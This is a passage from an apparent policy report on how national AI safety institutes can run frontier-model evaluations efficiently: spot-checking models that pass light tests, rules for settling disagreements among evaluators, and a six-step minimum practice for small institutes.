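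Duplicate work also takes up the time of scarce experts. Evaluators can limit this by repeating only the tests that could change a decision. According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute similarly advises evaluators with few resources to decide which results would change the next step, and to begin with light tests to see whether a closer look is worthwhile.

Light tests can miss dangers, so the institute should also give the full tests to a few randomly chosen models that passed the light ones. Without these checks, it might never learn that its light tests were failing. Even with them, it may discover a problem slowly. If 20 models passed in a year and four of them were dangerous, fully testing two at random would include a dangerous one only 37% of the time.

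Disagreement among evaluators can delay a decision. The Center for European Policy Analysis warns that companies could face a confusing patchwork if every government develops its own standards. Before testing, evaluators should therefore agree on how to resolve disputes. A reasonable rule is that a finding stands if one team demonstrates a dangerous ability and another team can repeat the demonstration, however many others failed to find the ability.

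The second team is necessary because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of evaluators. If each of five evaluators wrongly flags 5% of safe models, and their errors are independent, about 23% of safe models will be flagged by at least one. The rule should also set a deadline, perhaps two weeks. If the teams still disagree then, a named official should decide and publish the dissenting view. When the dispute is about values, the evaluators can publish the score under each scoring rule.

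### A minimum for a small institute

An institute with only a few technical staff can't do all of this. It can use shared software and public tests for most of its work and still protect its most important findings:

1. Before each evaluation, write down the question, the decision it will inform and the result that would change that decision. Ask someone outside the team to look for dangers that the question leaves out.
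2. If a result could change a release decision, ask another institute to build the test separately from the written question. Compare scores before exchanging code. Where possible, check the result with a different method too.
3. Have people mark about 100 answers without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, then compare the two sets one by one. If the true rate of disagreement is near the 23% that the Network found for its larger judge, a random sample of this size will estimate it to within about eight points.
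4. Once a year, exchange planted flaws with another institute. Even ten can expose a serious weakness, though finding all ten proves little.
5. Keep a private set of questions, if necessary by sharing the work of writing them with other institutes. Let at least one of those institutes check the whole set.
6. Publish the five items in ISED's minimum report, and give every regular test a review date.

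The first and last of these need little more than staff time. If the institute can afford only one of the others, it should usually start by checking its AI judge against human judgments, because a faulty judge can distort every evaluation that uses it. An institute that scores its tests with fixed rules should start with the separate rebuild instead.
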